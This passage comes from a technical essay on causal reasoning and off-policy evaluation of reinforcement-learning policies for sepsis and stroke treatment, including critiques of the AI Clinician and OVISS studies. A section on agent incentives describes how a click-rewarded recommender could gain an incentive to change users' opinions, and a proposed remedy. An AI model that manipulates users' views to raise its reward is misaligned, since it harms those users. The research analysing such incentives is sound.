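| Severity → dose | Doctors also act on bedside impressions that nobody records | Assumed |
| Dose → later blood pressure | Vasopressors narrow the blood vessels | Experiment |
| Dose → later lactate | Better circulation may lower it | Assumed |
| Later blood pressure → death | Organs need pressure to receive blood, but more pressure may not help further | Theory when pressure is very low, otherwise assumed |
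| Dose → death by other routes | Narrowed vessels can starve some tissues of blood | Theory |
| No arrow from later lactate to death | Lactate may only be a sign of how ill the patient is | Assumed |

In this draft, one path leads from the dose through blood pressure to death, although the arrow from blood pressure to death is doubtful over part of the range. Another path leads from the dose to lactate and stops there. Lactate is therefore like the barometer reading in Ashton's experiment, and choosing doses for their effect on lactate would be a proxy-targeting error. But if the last row of the table is wrong and high lactate itself does harm, choosing doses this way might be sensible, so the team should first investigate whether lactate is harmful.

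### What a path makes possible

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a result that supports the fifth step. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with special nodes for the decision and the utility, the quantity the agent maximises. For a trained system, the utility is the reward. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe when it decides.

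Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a means to more utility. Formally, let U be the utility, d an alternative decision, and X_d the value X would take under d. Let U(X_d) be the utility if X took that value but the actual decision stayed in place in every other respect. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, E[U(X_d)] differs from E[U] given what the agent observes.

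The theorem applies to diagrams with a single decision. Such a diagram permits this incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. The path is necessary because changing the decision can't change X without a path from the decision to X, and changing X can't change the utility without a path from X to the utility. In either case the two expectations are equal. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues show how to choose functions and probabilities that produce the incentive in any diagram with such a path. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible, not how strong it would be.

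In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) had already argued that older criteria overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy. One such criterion, the value of control, depends only on whether the agent would gain from being able to set a variable. Ashton's dog would gain a great deal from setting the air pressure, but it has no control incentive on the pressure because none of its actions can affect it.

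The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts influence a user's opinions and opinions influence clicks, so the diagram shows that the system could have an incentive to change opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer raises the reward. This remedy depends on the model predicting what the original user would have clicked, without learning from changes that earlier posts caused.

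In the barometer problem, no path leads from the reading to the weather, so pressing the button can't bring sunshine. But the dog also uses the reading to decide whether to wear the coat at the next step, and that choice affects the reward. A diagram of two steps therefore has a path from the button to the reward, through the reading and the dog's later choice.

A path that runs through a signal and a later decision can be legitimate. When a doctor orders a blood test, the patient may benefit because the doctor knows more, whereas pressing the button leaves the dog knowing less. When the only path to the outcome runs through the policy's own later choices, the team should check whether the action makes the signal a better or worse guide to its cause. This matters in sepsis treatment, where the system chooses doses repeatedly. Everitt and colleagues note that the choice of a whole policy can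 count as one decision, but the later doses then lie on the paths from that decision to the outcome.

The theorem describes optimal policies, and a trained policy may not be optimal. If a policy works to change a variable that has no path to its reward, either the graph lacks an arrow or the policy has learned something false. A change in such a variable may instead be a side effect, which the definition excludes. For example, a vasopressor dose chosen for its effect on blood pressure may also alter lactate.

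It helps to draw the reward and the outcome as separate nodes. In the vasopressin study by Kalimouttou and colleagues, the reward included lactate, so an arrow ran from lactate to the reward. Even an agent with a correct causal model would have been rewarded for lowering lactate, whether or not patients lived longer. Sun and Tang reward only survival, so if lactate doesn't affect survival, a policy that aimed to lower lactate in their version would be relying on an incorrect causal model.

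### A useless drug that looks deadly

The arrow from severity to dose can reverse the conclusions that a system draws from its records. Suppose that half the patients are severe and half are mild. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe and 20% of the mild. Of the severe patients 40% die, and of the mild 10%, and the drug makes no difference to either. For every 100 patients, the records then contain:

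| Patients | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40, of whom 16 die (40%) | 10, of whom 4 die (40%) |
| Mild | 10, of whom 1 dies (10%) | 40, of whom 4 die (10%) |
| All | 50, of whom 17 die (34%) | 50, of whom 8 die (16%) |

The drug appears to double the death rate because most of the patients who received it were severely ill. Comparing severe cases only with severe cases, and mild with mild, removes the difference. Averaging the death rates for severe and mild cases over all patients gives 25% with the drug and 25% without.

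A useful drug could look harmful for the same reason. If it prevented a quarter of the deaths among treated patients, 25.5% of those patients would still die, compared with 16% of untreated patients. It would have to prevent more than half of those deaths before the treated group had the lower death rate. A policy trained without data on severity could learn to withhold a drug that saves lives.

### Leaving out a common cause

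The example is easy to correct because the table includes severity. Real records usually contain only signs of it. Suppose the database holds lactate, which is high in 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, but the doctors judged severity directly at the bedside. Among patients with high lactate, 38% of the treated and 25% of the untreated die. Among those with low lactate, the figures are 25% and 12%. Adjusting for lactate shrinks the false difference from 18 percentage points to about 13, which removes only about a quarter of the error.

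A team can't record everything, so it needs to know which omissions matter. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) gives an exact condition for records that merge different patient histories into one. The same problem arises whenever someone condenses data before others use it. For example, Yahoo! reduced 1,193 user features to six dimensions for a recommender and released only the six.

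Their condition uses a weight, the probability that the new policy would take an action divided by the probability that the old decision-makers took it. Records may merge two kinds of case if both have the same weights. For a policy of treating everyone, the weight is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a severe patient and 1/0.2 = 5 for a mild one, so the records must include severity. A cause of death that influenced neither the doctors' doses nor the new policy's would leave the weights equal, and the team could safely omit it.

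Suppose the records don't show which patients were severe, but an analyst knows that half were, and that doctors gave the drug to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. The deaths in the example would then be consistent with a death rate anywhere from 21% to 59% if everyone received the drug. If the analyst also assumes that severe patients die at least as often as mild ones, the range narrows to between 21% and 34%. Knowledge from outside the records can therefore help, provided that the team writes it down as an assumption.

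### Adjusting for a result of the treatment

Teams worried about missing causes often adjust for every measurement they have, which can create an error in data that had none. Suppose doctors assign the same useless drug by coin flip, and 25% of patients die in each group. The drug does raise blood pressure, which stays low only in severe patients who don't receive it.

An analyst now compares only the patients whose blood pressure was normal after treatment, and finds that 25% of the treated and 10% of the untreated died. The untreated patients in this group all had mild disease, whereas the treated ones included patients with severe disease whose blood pressure the drug had returned to normal. Although the experiment was sound, this comparison makes a harmless drug appear to raise the death rate by 15 percentage points.

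Blood pressure after the dose is a collider, a variable with arrows coming into it from two others, here the dose and severity. A path through a collider carries no association unless someone selects on or adjusts for the collider or something it affects. Adjusting for a variable in the middle of a causal chain causes a different error, because it removes the effect that passes through that variable. If a drug saves lives by raising blood pressure, comparing patients who ended up with the same pressure hides the benefit.

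For a single dose, the analysis should adjust only for what came before it. Repeated doses are harder, because a blood pressure reading can be both a result of the morning's dose and a reason for the afternoon's. The analysis has to adjust for the reading to avoid confounding the estimate of the afternoon dose's effect, but doing so in one overall comparison distorts the estimate for the morning dose. The analysis therefore has to take the doses in order, using at each one only what was known by then.

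### Getting the time order wrong

Hospital staff take measurements and change doses at irregular times, but most reinforcement learning methods are designed for regular time steps. Researchers therefore divide each patient's stay into windows and summarise what happened in each. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 studies of reinforcement learning from past healthcare records and found that 43 used data resampled in this way. Of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour windows, two used only one-hour windows and one used both.

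A four-hour window can easily contain a dose and blood pressure measurements from both before and after it. If researchers average the measurements over the window and treat the average as what the doctor saw before giving the dose, the average that supposedly explains the dose is partly a result of it. *Off by a beat*, by Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, deals with this error.

The 100 patients treated at the doctors' discretion show how large the error can be. Suppose every severely ill patient starts with low blood pressure, every mildly ill patient has normal pressure, and the drug always restores normal pressure.

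| When staff measured blood pressure | Low pressure | Normal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dose | 50 patients, 40 treated (80%) | 50 patients, 10 treated (20%) |
| After the dose | 10 patients, none treated | 90 patients, 50 treated (56%) |

A system that learned to imitate the doctors from the second row would never treat a patient with low blood pressure and would treat more than half of those with normal pressure. The distortion would usually be smaller in practice, because real drugs don't always work and real time windows mix early and late readings. But its direction is dangerous, because the better a drug corrects a signal, the more often the records pair the drug with a normal-looking signal.

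Sun and Tang avoid this by building the patient's state from one window and taking the dose from the next, so no measurement in the state can result from the dose paired with it. Frost and colleagues call this the recommended approach but found that it introduces a different error. For example, a doctor might see high blood sugar at 9:10 and raise the insulin at 9:24. With one-hour windows, the state paired with that decision comes from between 8:00 and 9:00, when the blood sugar may have been normal. The high reading that led to the decision appears in the following state, as though it were a result of the insulin.

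To find out how common this is, Frost and colleagues examined the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin. They found 39,342 high readings followed by an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 low readings followed by a reduction or a stop, with a median delay of 8 minutes. More than 70% of these pairs fell inside a single window and so appeared in reverse order. The share was high even with one-hour windows and rose as the windows widened. This agrees with a rough calculation: if high readings are spread evenly over the hour, a response 14 minutes later falls in the same hour about 77% of the time. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

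Frost and colleagues then measured the consequences in a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US drug regulator accepts as a substitute for animal studies. They modified it so that each insulin decision lasted for a random time between ten minutes and two hours. A partly trained agent generated the treatment records, standing in for a competent but imperfect doctor. The researchers then used three learning methods to train policies on four versions of those records: with the original timing, split into ten-minute decisions, and averaged over two-hour and four-hour windows. They ran each combination 50 times and tested the policies on virtual patients excluded from training.

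The two methods designed to improve on the recorded decisions did best with the original timing, where they clearly outperformed the simulated doctor. Every method trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated doctor, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. Scoring the policies on the same averaged records hid the problem because the predicted rewards were 1.5 to 3 times as high as those the policies earned.

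Reversed cause and effect can't account for all of this loss. Splitting each decision into ten-minute pieces doesn't reverse anything, yet policies trained on those records also did worse than those trained on the original timing. They had learned to expect a chance to correct the dose every ten minutes, and Frost and colleagues suspect that treating one long decision as many short ones also gives errors more chances to build up. The simulator may exaggerate the harm as well, because it has few measurements to compensate for lost information and its decision times were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates.

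Narrower windows partly solve the problem. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours. With one of their two training set-ups, the one- and two-hour windows gave the best and most stable results overall. But Sun and Tang could only estimate the policies' performance from past records. Even a one-hour window also contains many reversals, because the typical delay is 14 minutes.

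A better remedy is to keep the original times. Semi-Markov methods use each decision's actual duration, add up the rewards received during it and discount later rewards by the time elapsed. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) proposed this approach for medical records in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, and Frost and colleagues used it for their own training. Only one of the 50 studies in their review explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

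### Which parts of a graph data can refute

A missing arrow can imply that two variables are unrelated once certain others are held fixed, and the records may contradict this. Ashton's graph has no arrow from the button to the weather. In the version where pressure doesn't carry over from one period to the next, sunshine should therefore follow a low reading 18% of the time, whether the dog presses the button or waits. If the records showed 18% after waiting and 40% after pressing, the graph would be wrong. Either the button affects the weather or the dog knows something about the weather that the graph leaves out. The test doesn't require observing the pressure.

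Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a small sample can miss a real difference and two effects can cancel out. The test also reveals little about the arrows that are present, since an arrow allows for a strong effect or almost none. A correlation between two variables doesn't show which way the arrow points, so the direction has to come from the time order and knowledge of the process. Everitt and colleagues show by example that most of their incentive results need arrows that represent real causes.

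The sepsis graph offers fewer tests of this kind, because severity connects almost everything and nobody measures it directly. Negative controls, a tool from epidemiology, can help. These are comparisons in which the treatment can't have had an effect, so any difference must have another source. Suppose that 50% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones arrived with kidney damage, before anyone gave the drug. In the example's records, 42% of treated patients and 18% of untreated patients would then have arrived with kidney damage, a difference the drug can't have caused. If the difference remains after the analyst adjusts for the recorded signs of severity, those signs are not enough to account for severity.

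The method also works with a treatment that can't affect the outcome. If patients who received a routine skin cream seem to survive sepsis more often, it's probably because nurses had time for skin care mainly with the healthier patients.

A negative control detects only the hidden causes that it shares with the real comparison. A family's decision to withdraw treatment from a dying relative affects both the dose and the death, but may be unrelated to kidney damage on arrival. A control based on that damage would then show no difference even though the main comparison was badly wrong. Teams should therefore choose each control with a particular hidden variable in mind and record which one it could reveal.

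No test on the records can rule out every hidden confounder. Without the severity column, the records of the useless drug show 34% deaths among the treated and 16% among the untreated. These figures exactly fit both a graph with hidden severity and a drug that does nothing, and a graph with no hidden variable and a drug that kills. The data can't contradict the second graph because a direct link between dose and death implies no independence to test. "No hidden common cause" is therefore marked "assumed" unless someone controlled how the doses were assigned. A trial that assigned the drug by coin flip would show which explanation is right, since the first predicts 25% deaths in both groups and the second predicts 34% among the treated and 16% among the untreated.

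## Testing the policy on past records

Once a team has a causal graph and a trained policy, it can use records held back from training to estimate how well the policy would do. But other people made the decisions in those records, so the records don't show what would have happened under the policy. Off-policy evaluation tries to infer this from the decisions those people did make. For medical systems, it often provides the only numerical evidence available before a trial.

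### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling gives more weight to cases in which the old decision-makers happened to act as the new policy would. Let h be the recorded history up to a decision and a the action taken. Write π(a | h) for the probability that the new policy takes that action, and b(a | h) for the probability that the old decision-makers took it. A case with T decisions gets the weight

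w = [π(a₁ | h₁) / b(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π(a_T | h_T) / b(a_T | h_T)]

The analyst multiplies each case's total reward by its weight and averages the results. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. This adds a small bias but makes the estimate steadier.

In the example of the useless sepsis drug, the weights for a policy of treating everyone are again 1.25 for severe patients and 5 for mild ones. The 50 treated patients then represent all 100, because 40 × 1.25 + 10 × 5 = 100. Their weighted deaths are 16 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 25, which gives the correct death rate of 25%. If the records omit severity, every treated patient gets a weight of 2, which gives an incorrect estimate of 34%.

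The method also needs support, meaning that the old decision-makers must sometimes have taken each action the new policy would take. If nobody received a treatment, the records contain no outcomes for it that could be reweighted.

### How many records count

A few large weights can dominate the estimate. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the sum of the weights squared, divided by the sum of the squared weights:

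effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

If all the weights are equal, the effective size is the number of records. With 99 records of weight 0.1 and one of weight 50, the weights add up to 59.9 and their squares to 2,500.99, so the effective size is 59.9² / 2,500.99, or about 1.4. The heaviest record has 83% of the total weight. If the patient in that record lived, the estimated survival rate is at least 83%, and if that patient died, it is at most 17%, whatever happened to the other 99.

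Long treatments make this worse because the weights multiply. The sepsis records that Sun and Tang used cover 18,377 stays of up to 52 hours, with a decision every four hours, or up to 13 per stay. Suppose a policy always recommends one particular dose, and doctors choose that dose 80% of the time at each decision. If every stay ran the full 52 hours, about 5.5% of them, or roughly 1,000, would match the policy throughout. If doctors chose that dose half the time, about two stays would match.

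An estimate with a large effective sample size can still be wrong, because the measure reflects noise and not confounding. In the drug example, the effective size is 32 with the correct weights and 50 with the wrong ones, which ignore severity. Leaving out a confounder makes the weights more even, so the biased analysis looks better supported.

### Predicting the value instead

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying weights by predicting rewards. It starts at the last decision and works backwards:

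1. Fit a model that predicts the final reward from the history and the action.
2. For each history, average the predictions over the actions the new policy would take. This gives the value of reaching that point.
3. Move back one decision and fit a model that predicts the immediate reward plus the discounted value from step 2.
4. Repeat until the first decision, then average the values over the patients' starting conditions.

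The evaluation produces a number even when the policy recommends treatments that doctors almost never gave. In those cases the model is extrapolating, and a reader cannot tell that from the number alone.

Some researchers skip this procedure and report the values that the learning algorithm assigned to its own actions. Those values tend to be too high because the learner chooses the action with the highest estimate, which favours actions overestimated by chance, and the same estimates then serve as the evaluation. Fitted Q-evaluation instead fits a new model to a fixed policy and never picks the maximum. According to *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), Tang and Wiens (2021) found that its policy rankings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true order, compared with less than 0.3 for rankings based on the learners' own values.

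Doubly robust methods combine weighting and prediction. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the analyst starts with the fitted Q-estimate and adds the average of the model's prediction errors, each multiplied by its importance weight. Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts a 34% death rate for every treated patient in the drug example, but the weights are right. The weighted errors average −9 percentage points, which corrects the estimate to 25%. The method gives the right answer in large samples if either the outcome model or the weights are right, but an unrecorded confounder usually makes both wrong.

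### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known medical claim based on such an estimate comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). The system learned doses of fluids and vasopressors from about 17,000 intensive-care stays in a Boston database, using four-hour windows. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to estimate that the policy was reliably better, on average, than the clinicians. They also examined about 79,000 stays from other American hospitals and found the lowest mortality among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the system recommended.

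*Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) raises three concerns about such claims. The algorithm may lack some of the information the doctors used, the effective sample size may be far smaller than the database, and the policy may not behave as intended with new patients. Komorowski and two of his co-authors on the AI Clinician study also co-wrote the guidelines.

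Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the AI Clinician after examining the course of treatment it proposed for individual patients, because a good average value doesn't establish that any particular patient's doses make sense. Komorowski and colleagues published a longer explanation of their methods the same year, but it couldn't include outcomes for patients treated under the policy.

The finding about matching doses is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, a rule of never giving the useless sepsis drug has no effect on survival. Yet 16% of patients whose care matched the rule died, compared with 34% of the others, an odds ratio of 0.37. The rule appears highly effective because doctors withheld the drug mainly from patients who were likely to survive anyway.

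The claim that the AI Clinician's policy beats clinicians remains unconfirmed eight years after the study. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) lists the AI Clinician as tested only on past records and not deployed, though doctors have begun evaluating a system of that name in live use.

### What the vasopressin study was

Kalimouttou and colleagues state that they derived and validated the rule in their vasopressin study, known as OVISS, entirely in observational data, and their validation records date from between 2008 and 2023. The rule covered only when to start vasopressin, not fluids. No clinician saw its recommendations, so none could have adhered to them. Papareddy and colleagues mistakenly describe the study as a prospective validation in real intensive-care units, with greater adherence to the treatments the AI suggested.

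Kalimouttou and colleagues recorded, for each hour of treatment, whether the clinician's action matched the rule. They then compared the odds of death, weighting the records to account for the measurements that influenced each decision. The odds ratio of 0.81 estimates the benefit of following the rule only if those measurements captured every relevant reason for starting or delaying vasopressin. Otherwise, it partly reflects which patients the doctors chose to treat early. *OVISS*, an appraisal on the intensive-care research review website The Bottom Line, lists information that doctors use at the bedside but the model lacked, including heart ultrasound, changes within the hour and how quickly colour returns to pressed skin.

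According to The Bottom Line, neither of two falsification tests produced a false positive. One replaced the outcome with whether death fell in an odd or even hour. This is a poor test for hidden severity, because very ill patients are no more likely to die in an odd hour than in an even one. The other replaced the learned rule with "start vasopressin two hours after shock begins". This test is more useful, because a doctor's hidden reasons for starting early could also affect agreement with that rule.

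The other main result was an estimated gain in reward of 31 (95% confidence interval 15 to 52), from weighted importance sampling. The Bottom Line gives the reward weights: −20 for death, +1 for each hour survived, +3 for an improved organ failure score, and +1 each for improvements in lactate, blood pressure and norepinephrine dose. Mortality in the outside hospitals was at most 43%, so preventing every death would remove an average penalty of no more than 8.6. Over two-thirds of the estimated gain must therefore come from hours survived and short-term signals. The Bottom Line also points out an oddity in counting hours, which is that a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same for survival as one who dies after 44.

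The algorithm also faced no penalty for choosing actions that clinicians had never taken in a given situation. Since the rule would start vasopressin in far more patients than clinicians did, the estimate relies on a minority of cases. Kalimouttou and colleagues capped the largest weights in their mortality analysis to keep it stable. The Bottom Line objects that readers can't judge the resulting bias without knowing how many weights they capped.

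Trials offer an outside comparison for the OVISS result. *ABC's of AI*, a guide for clinicians, calls the OVISS benefit larger than expected and cites pooled randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs with a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). When about 40% of patients die, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of roughly 0.9, which is within that range. The trials therefore neither confirm the result nor rule it out, and they tested the drug rather than this rule for timing it. The VASSPR trial is closer to the question. Its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes hospitals switching in random order between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and waiting until it reaches 0.4.

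### A gain that disappeared in a stroke registry

Rhee set out to show how an ordinary evaluation can produce a false improvement. The preprint uses records from 20 South Korean hospitals of 44,894 patients with ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to the brain. Rhee trained a policy to choose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The training method, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records. Rhee then used fitted Q-evaluation to compare the policy with the physicians.

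The outcome was each patient's score on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The standard reward was the negative of the score after three months, divided by six, with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery. Another version also penalised early deterioration. Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's score and subtracted the prediction from the actual score, so the reward measured whether patients did better or worse than expected.

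| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Three-month score minus prediction | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Three-month score minus prediction, with the unadjusted penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Three-month score and penalty, each minus its prediction | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
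| One-year score (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| One-year score minus prediction (35,744 patients) | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

The largest three-month gain was +0.0101 (p = 0.0002), but it fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291) after full adjustment. Rhee attributes the fall to "reward-embedded confounding", in which sicker patients receive more intensive treatment and have worse outcomes, so a reward based on the raw outcome lets severity affect the policy's estimated value. On this account, subtracting the predicted outcome removes the effect of severity and the false gain it produced.

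### What the subtraction can and cannot do

The explanation runs into a problem of algebra. Let f(x₀) be a prediction based only on features x₀ that were fixed before treatment. Subtracting the predicted score adds f(x₀)/6 to the reward. A policy's true value V(π) then becomes V(π) + c, where c is the discounted average of f(x₀)/6 over all patients. No policy can change features that were fixed before it acted, so c is the same for every policy and cancels out of any comparison:

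[V(π₁) + c] − [V(π₂) + c] = V(π₁) − V(π₂)

The subtraction doesn't change the true difference between the learned policy and the physicians, so a true difference of +0.0101 stays +0.0101. It can change the estimate of that difference, but if the state already contains the features used to make the prediction, the estimate should also stay the same, apart from fitting errors.

The prediction model used 743 features, while the policy's state had only 421. The additional features could have improved the estimate or made it worse. Suppose first that they include signs of severity from before treatment. In the sepsis example without a severity column, a model that includes severity would predict 34% deaths among the treated and 16% among the untreated, which match the recorded rates. Subtracting the predictions from those rates correctly leaves zero in both groups. But this is ordinary confounding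 by a variable missing from the state, and adding the variable to the state would also fix it.

The additional features may also include results of the treatment. When describing the state, Rhee mentions removing measurements made after the decisions, such as disability and stroke scores at discharge, length of stay and where the patient went next. For the prediction model, the preprint describes removing only the six treatment indicators. Read literally, this means the model kept the discharge scores, although the same appendix describes its features as available at admission. If a drug improved patients' condition by discharge, the model would predict a better outcome for them, and subtracting that prediction would remove part of the drug's real benefit. In that case c would no longer be the same for every policy. The model's accuracy is another reason to check, because it explained 75%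 of the variation in scores at one year but only 70% at three months, and forecasts usually become less accurate further ahead.

The three-month comparison also changes the goal, because the adjusted reward drops the extra terms for death and very good recovery. This could matter because, in a separate analysis of the registry, patients on two antiplatelet drugs had a death rate half a percentage point lower (p = 0.019). Rhee also retrained the policy for each reward. The effective sample size rose from 0.21% of the records with the standard reward to 2.5% with the adjusted one. Importance weights depend on actions, not rewards, so the two figures must come from different policies.

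The one-year comparison is cleaner because neither of its rewards has the extra terms, but the gain still vanished. The remaining possible reasons are retraining, fitting error, confounders missing from the state, and discharge information, which the preprint doesn't separate.

Two rows of the table suggest how much the estimate can vary because of the procedure itself. The rewards that gave −0.0065 and +0.0025 differ only in whether Rhee subtracted a prediction from the deterioration penalty. If that prediction used only features from before treatment, the subtraction can't have changed the true comparison between any two policies. Yet the estimate changed by 0.0090, nearly as much as the original gain of 0.0101. The fall therefore shows that the original gain was too fragile to act on, but not that confounding in the reward produced it.

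Rhee also reports that adjusting the disability score accounts for 218.6% of the fall, but that percentage depends on the order of the steps. Adjusting the score first moves the estimate by −0.0167, out of a total change of −0.0076. Based on the preprint's other figures, adjusting it second would move the estimate by about −0.0036, just under half the total.

A supporting analysis estimated the benefit of statins with separate outcome models for treated and untreated patients. Subtracting the predicted score reduced that benefit by 75%. This result is less independent than it appears because the models used 719 of the same 743 features, and subtracting a function of features in both models shouldn't change the difference between them. An analysis that didn't use the adjusted reward found that none of three treatments significantly reduced recurrent strokes. It is better evidence against a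 large benefit, though for a different outcome.

### How little the registry could settle

An effective sample size of 0.21% means that the 44,894 patients provided about as much information as 94 would. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Importance weights should average about 1, but this one alone would bring the average to more than 20 billion. If the weight came equally from two decisions, physicians had about a one in 31 million chance of making each choice, and no registry of this size can estimate a probability that small. Rhee reasonably rejected importance sampling and relied on fitted Q-evaluation, but the lack of comparable patients affects that method too, because it has to extrapolate.

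Under the standard reward, a doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from the fitted Q-estimate by 0.055, eight times the gain of 0.0069. Across about 450 training runs, the learners' own value estimates were 5 to 131 times as high as the fitted Q-estimates. This is a strong reason not to report the learners' estimates, although the true size of the exaggeration is unknown because fitted Q-evaluation is also only an estimate.

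Even at face value, the gain of 0.0101 was only about 6% of a point on the Rankin scale, since one point is worth 0.167 in the standard reward. The p-value comes from 15 evaluations on different splits of the same patients into training and test groups. It reflects how consistent the result was across those splits, not how much it would vary with new patients.

From this experience, Rhee proposes a six-step checklist:

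1. Report fitted Q-evaluation, and don't rely on the learner's own values if they are at least twice as high.
2. Check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the records before using importance sampling.
3. Calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the result.
4. Subtract predicted prognosis from the reward and see whether the gain survives.
5. Compare the result with causal methods that don't use reinforcement learning.
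6. Check whether the result holds across subgroups.

The first two steps are sound and take little effort. The fourth is informative only if the team holds the policy fixed, keeps every other term of the reward and uses only features recorded before the first decision. Any change in the estimate would then point to fitting error or to a confounder missing from the state. Rhee found that the AI Clinician study and two other prominent papers didn't report fitted Q-evaluation, but that omission doesn't make their results wrong. Rhee acknowledges that nobody has validated the checklist outside this registry. Rhee is the preprint's only author and works for JLK, a medical AI company. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis without permission to use the patient data.

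### How much hidden confounding would change the answer

Sensitivity analysis works out how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, does this with one number. If RR is the observed risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1, then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

An E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond what the recorded variables account for, to explain the whole result. If one association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. The 45% threshold that Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated for OVISS comes from an E-value, which The Bottom Line gives as 1.46. Because death was common, the square root of the odds ratio, 0.90, approximates the risk ratio, and its inverse, 1.11, gives an E-value of 1.46. The same calculation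 for the weaker end of the odds ratio's confidence interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a fairly weak confounder could make the result statistically insignificant.

A high E-value isn't proof of safety either. The useless sepsis drug has a risk ratio of 34/16, or 2.1, and an E-value of 3.7, which many readers would find reassuring. But severe patients were four times as likely to die as mild ones, and severity was four times as common among the treated. These two differences explain the entire effect. Readers therefore have to compare an E-value with what is known about the likely confounders.

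To get the figure of 18.37, Rhee replaced the risk ratio in the formula with the exponential of the ratio of the estimated gain to its standard error, so the figure mainly measures how precise the estimate is. Treating all 15 evaluations as independent, instead of using the preprint's more cautious assumption, raises it from 18 to 302 without any change in the gain. For continuous outcomes, VanderWeele and Ding suggest a conversion that divides the effect by the outcome's standard deviation. Applied roughly to a gain of 0.06 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.7, it gives an E-value of about 1.2. With a conventional calculation, the result wouldn't have passed a demanding test for hidden confounding, though Rhee presents it as one that passed such a test and still failed.

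Other methods produce a range instead of a threshold. They let unrecorded information multiply or divide the odds that a patient received the treatment by up to a chosen factor, then find the best and worst results consistent with the records. For the useless drug, with severity missing from the records, the ranges are:

| Largest factor allowed | Deaths if everyone received the drug | Deaths if nobody did |
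|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 34% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 26% to 44% | 11% to 22% |
| 2 | 20% to 51% | 9% to 28% |
| 4 | 11% to 67% | 5% to 43% |

The true figure is 25% in both columns. An analyst who allowed a factor of 1.5 would still conclude that the drug kills. With a factor of 2, the ranges overlap, and the analyst can no longer tell from the records whether it does. The actual factor was 4, because the odds of treatment were four to one for severe patients and one to four for mild ones, compared with even odds overall. Nobody can work out that factor from the records, so someone has to choose it using outside knowledge.

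Repeated decisions widen the ranges quickly. A factor of 1.2 at each of 13 decisions could change a patient's overall weight by a factor of nearly 11. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, showed that even slight confounding at every decision can badly bias an estimate. They got useful bounds by assuming that the hidden variable directly affects only one decision. That assumption might suit a single choice made on admission, but it is hard to defend for doses that doctors adjust all day based on their impressions. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, found bounds for processes without a fixed end, under assumptions about how the hidden variable behaves over time. With more data, their estimates approach the best possible bounds,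 which still form a range.

A team that uses these methods does not get a single answer and may be unable to tell which policy is better. If it adopts a new policy only when the worst case beats current practice, it will also reject some policies that would have helped.

### Repairing a policy that fails

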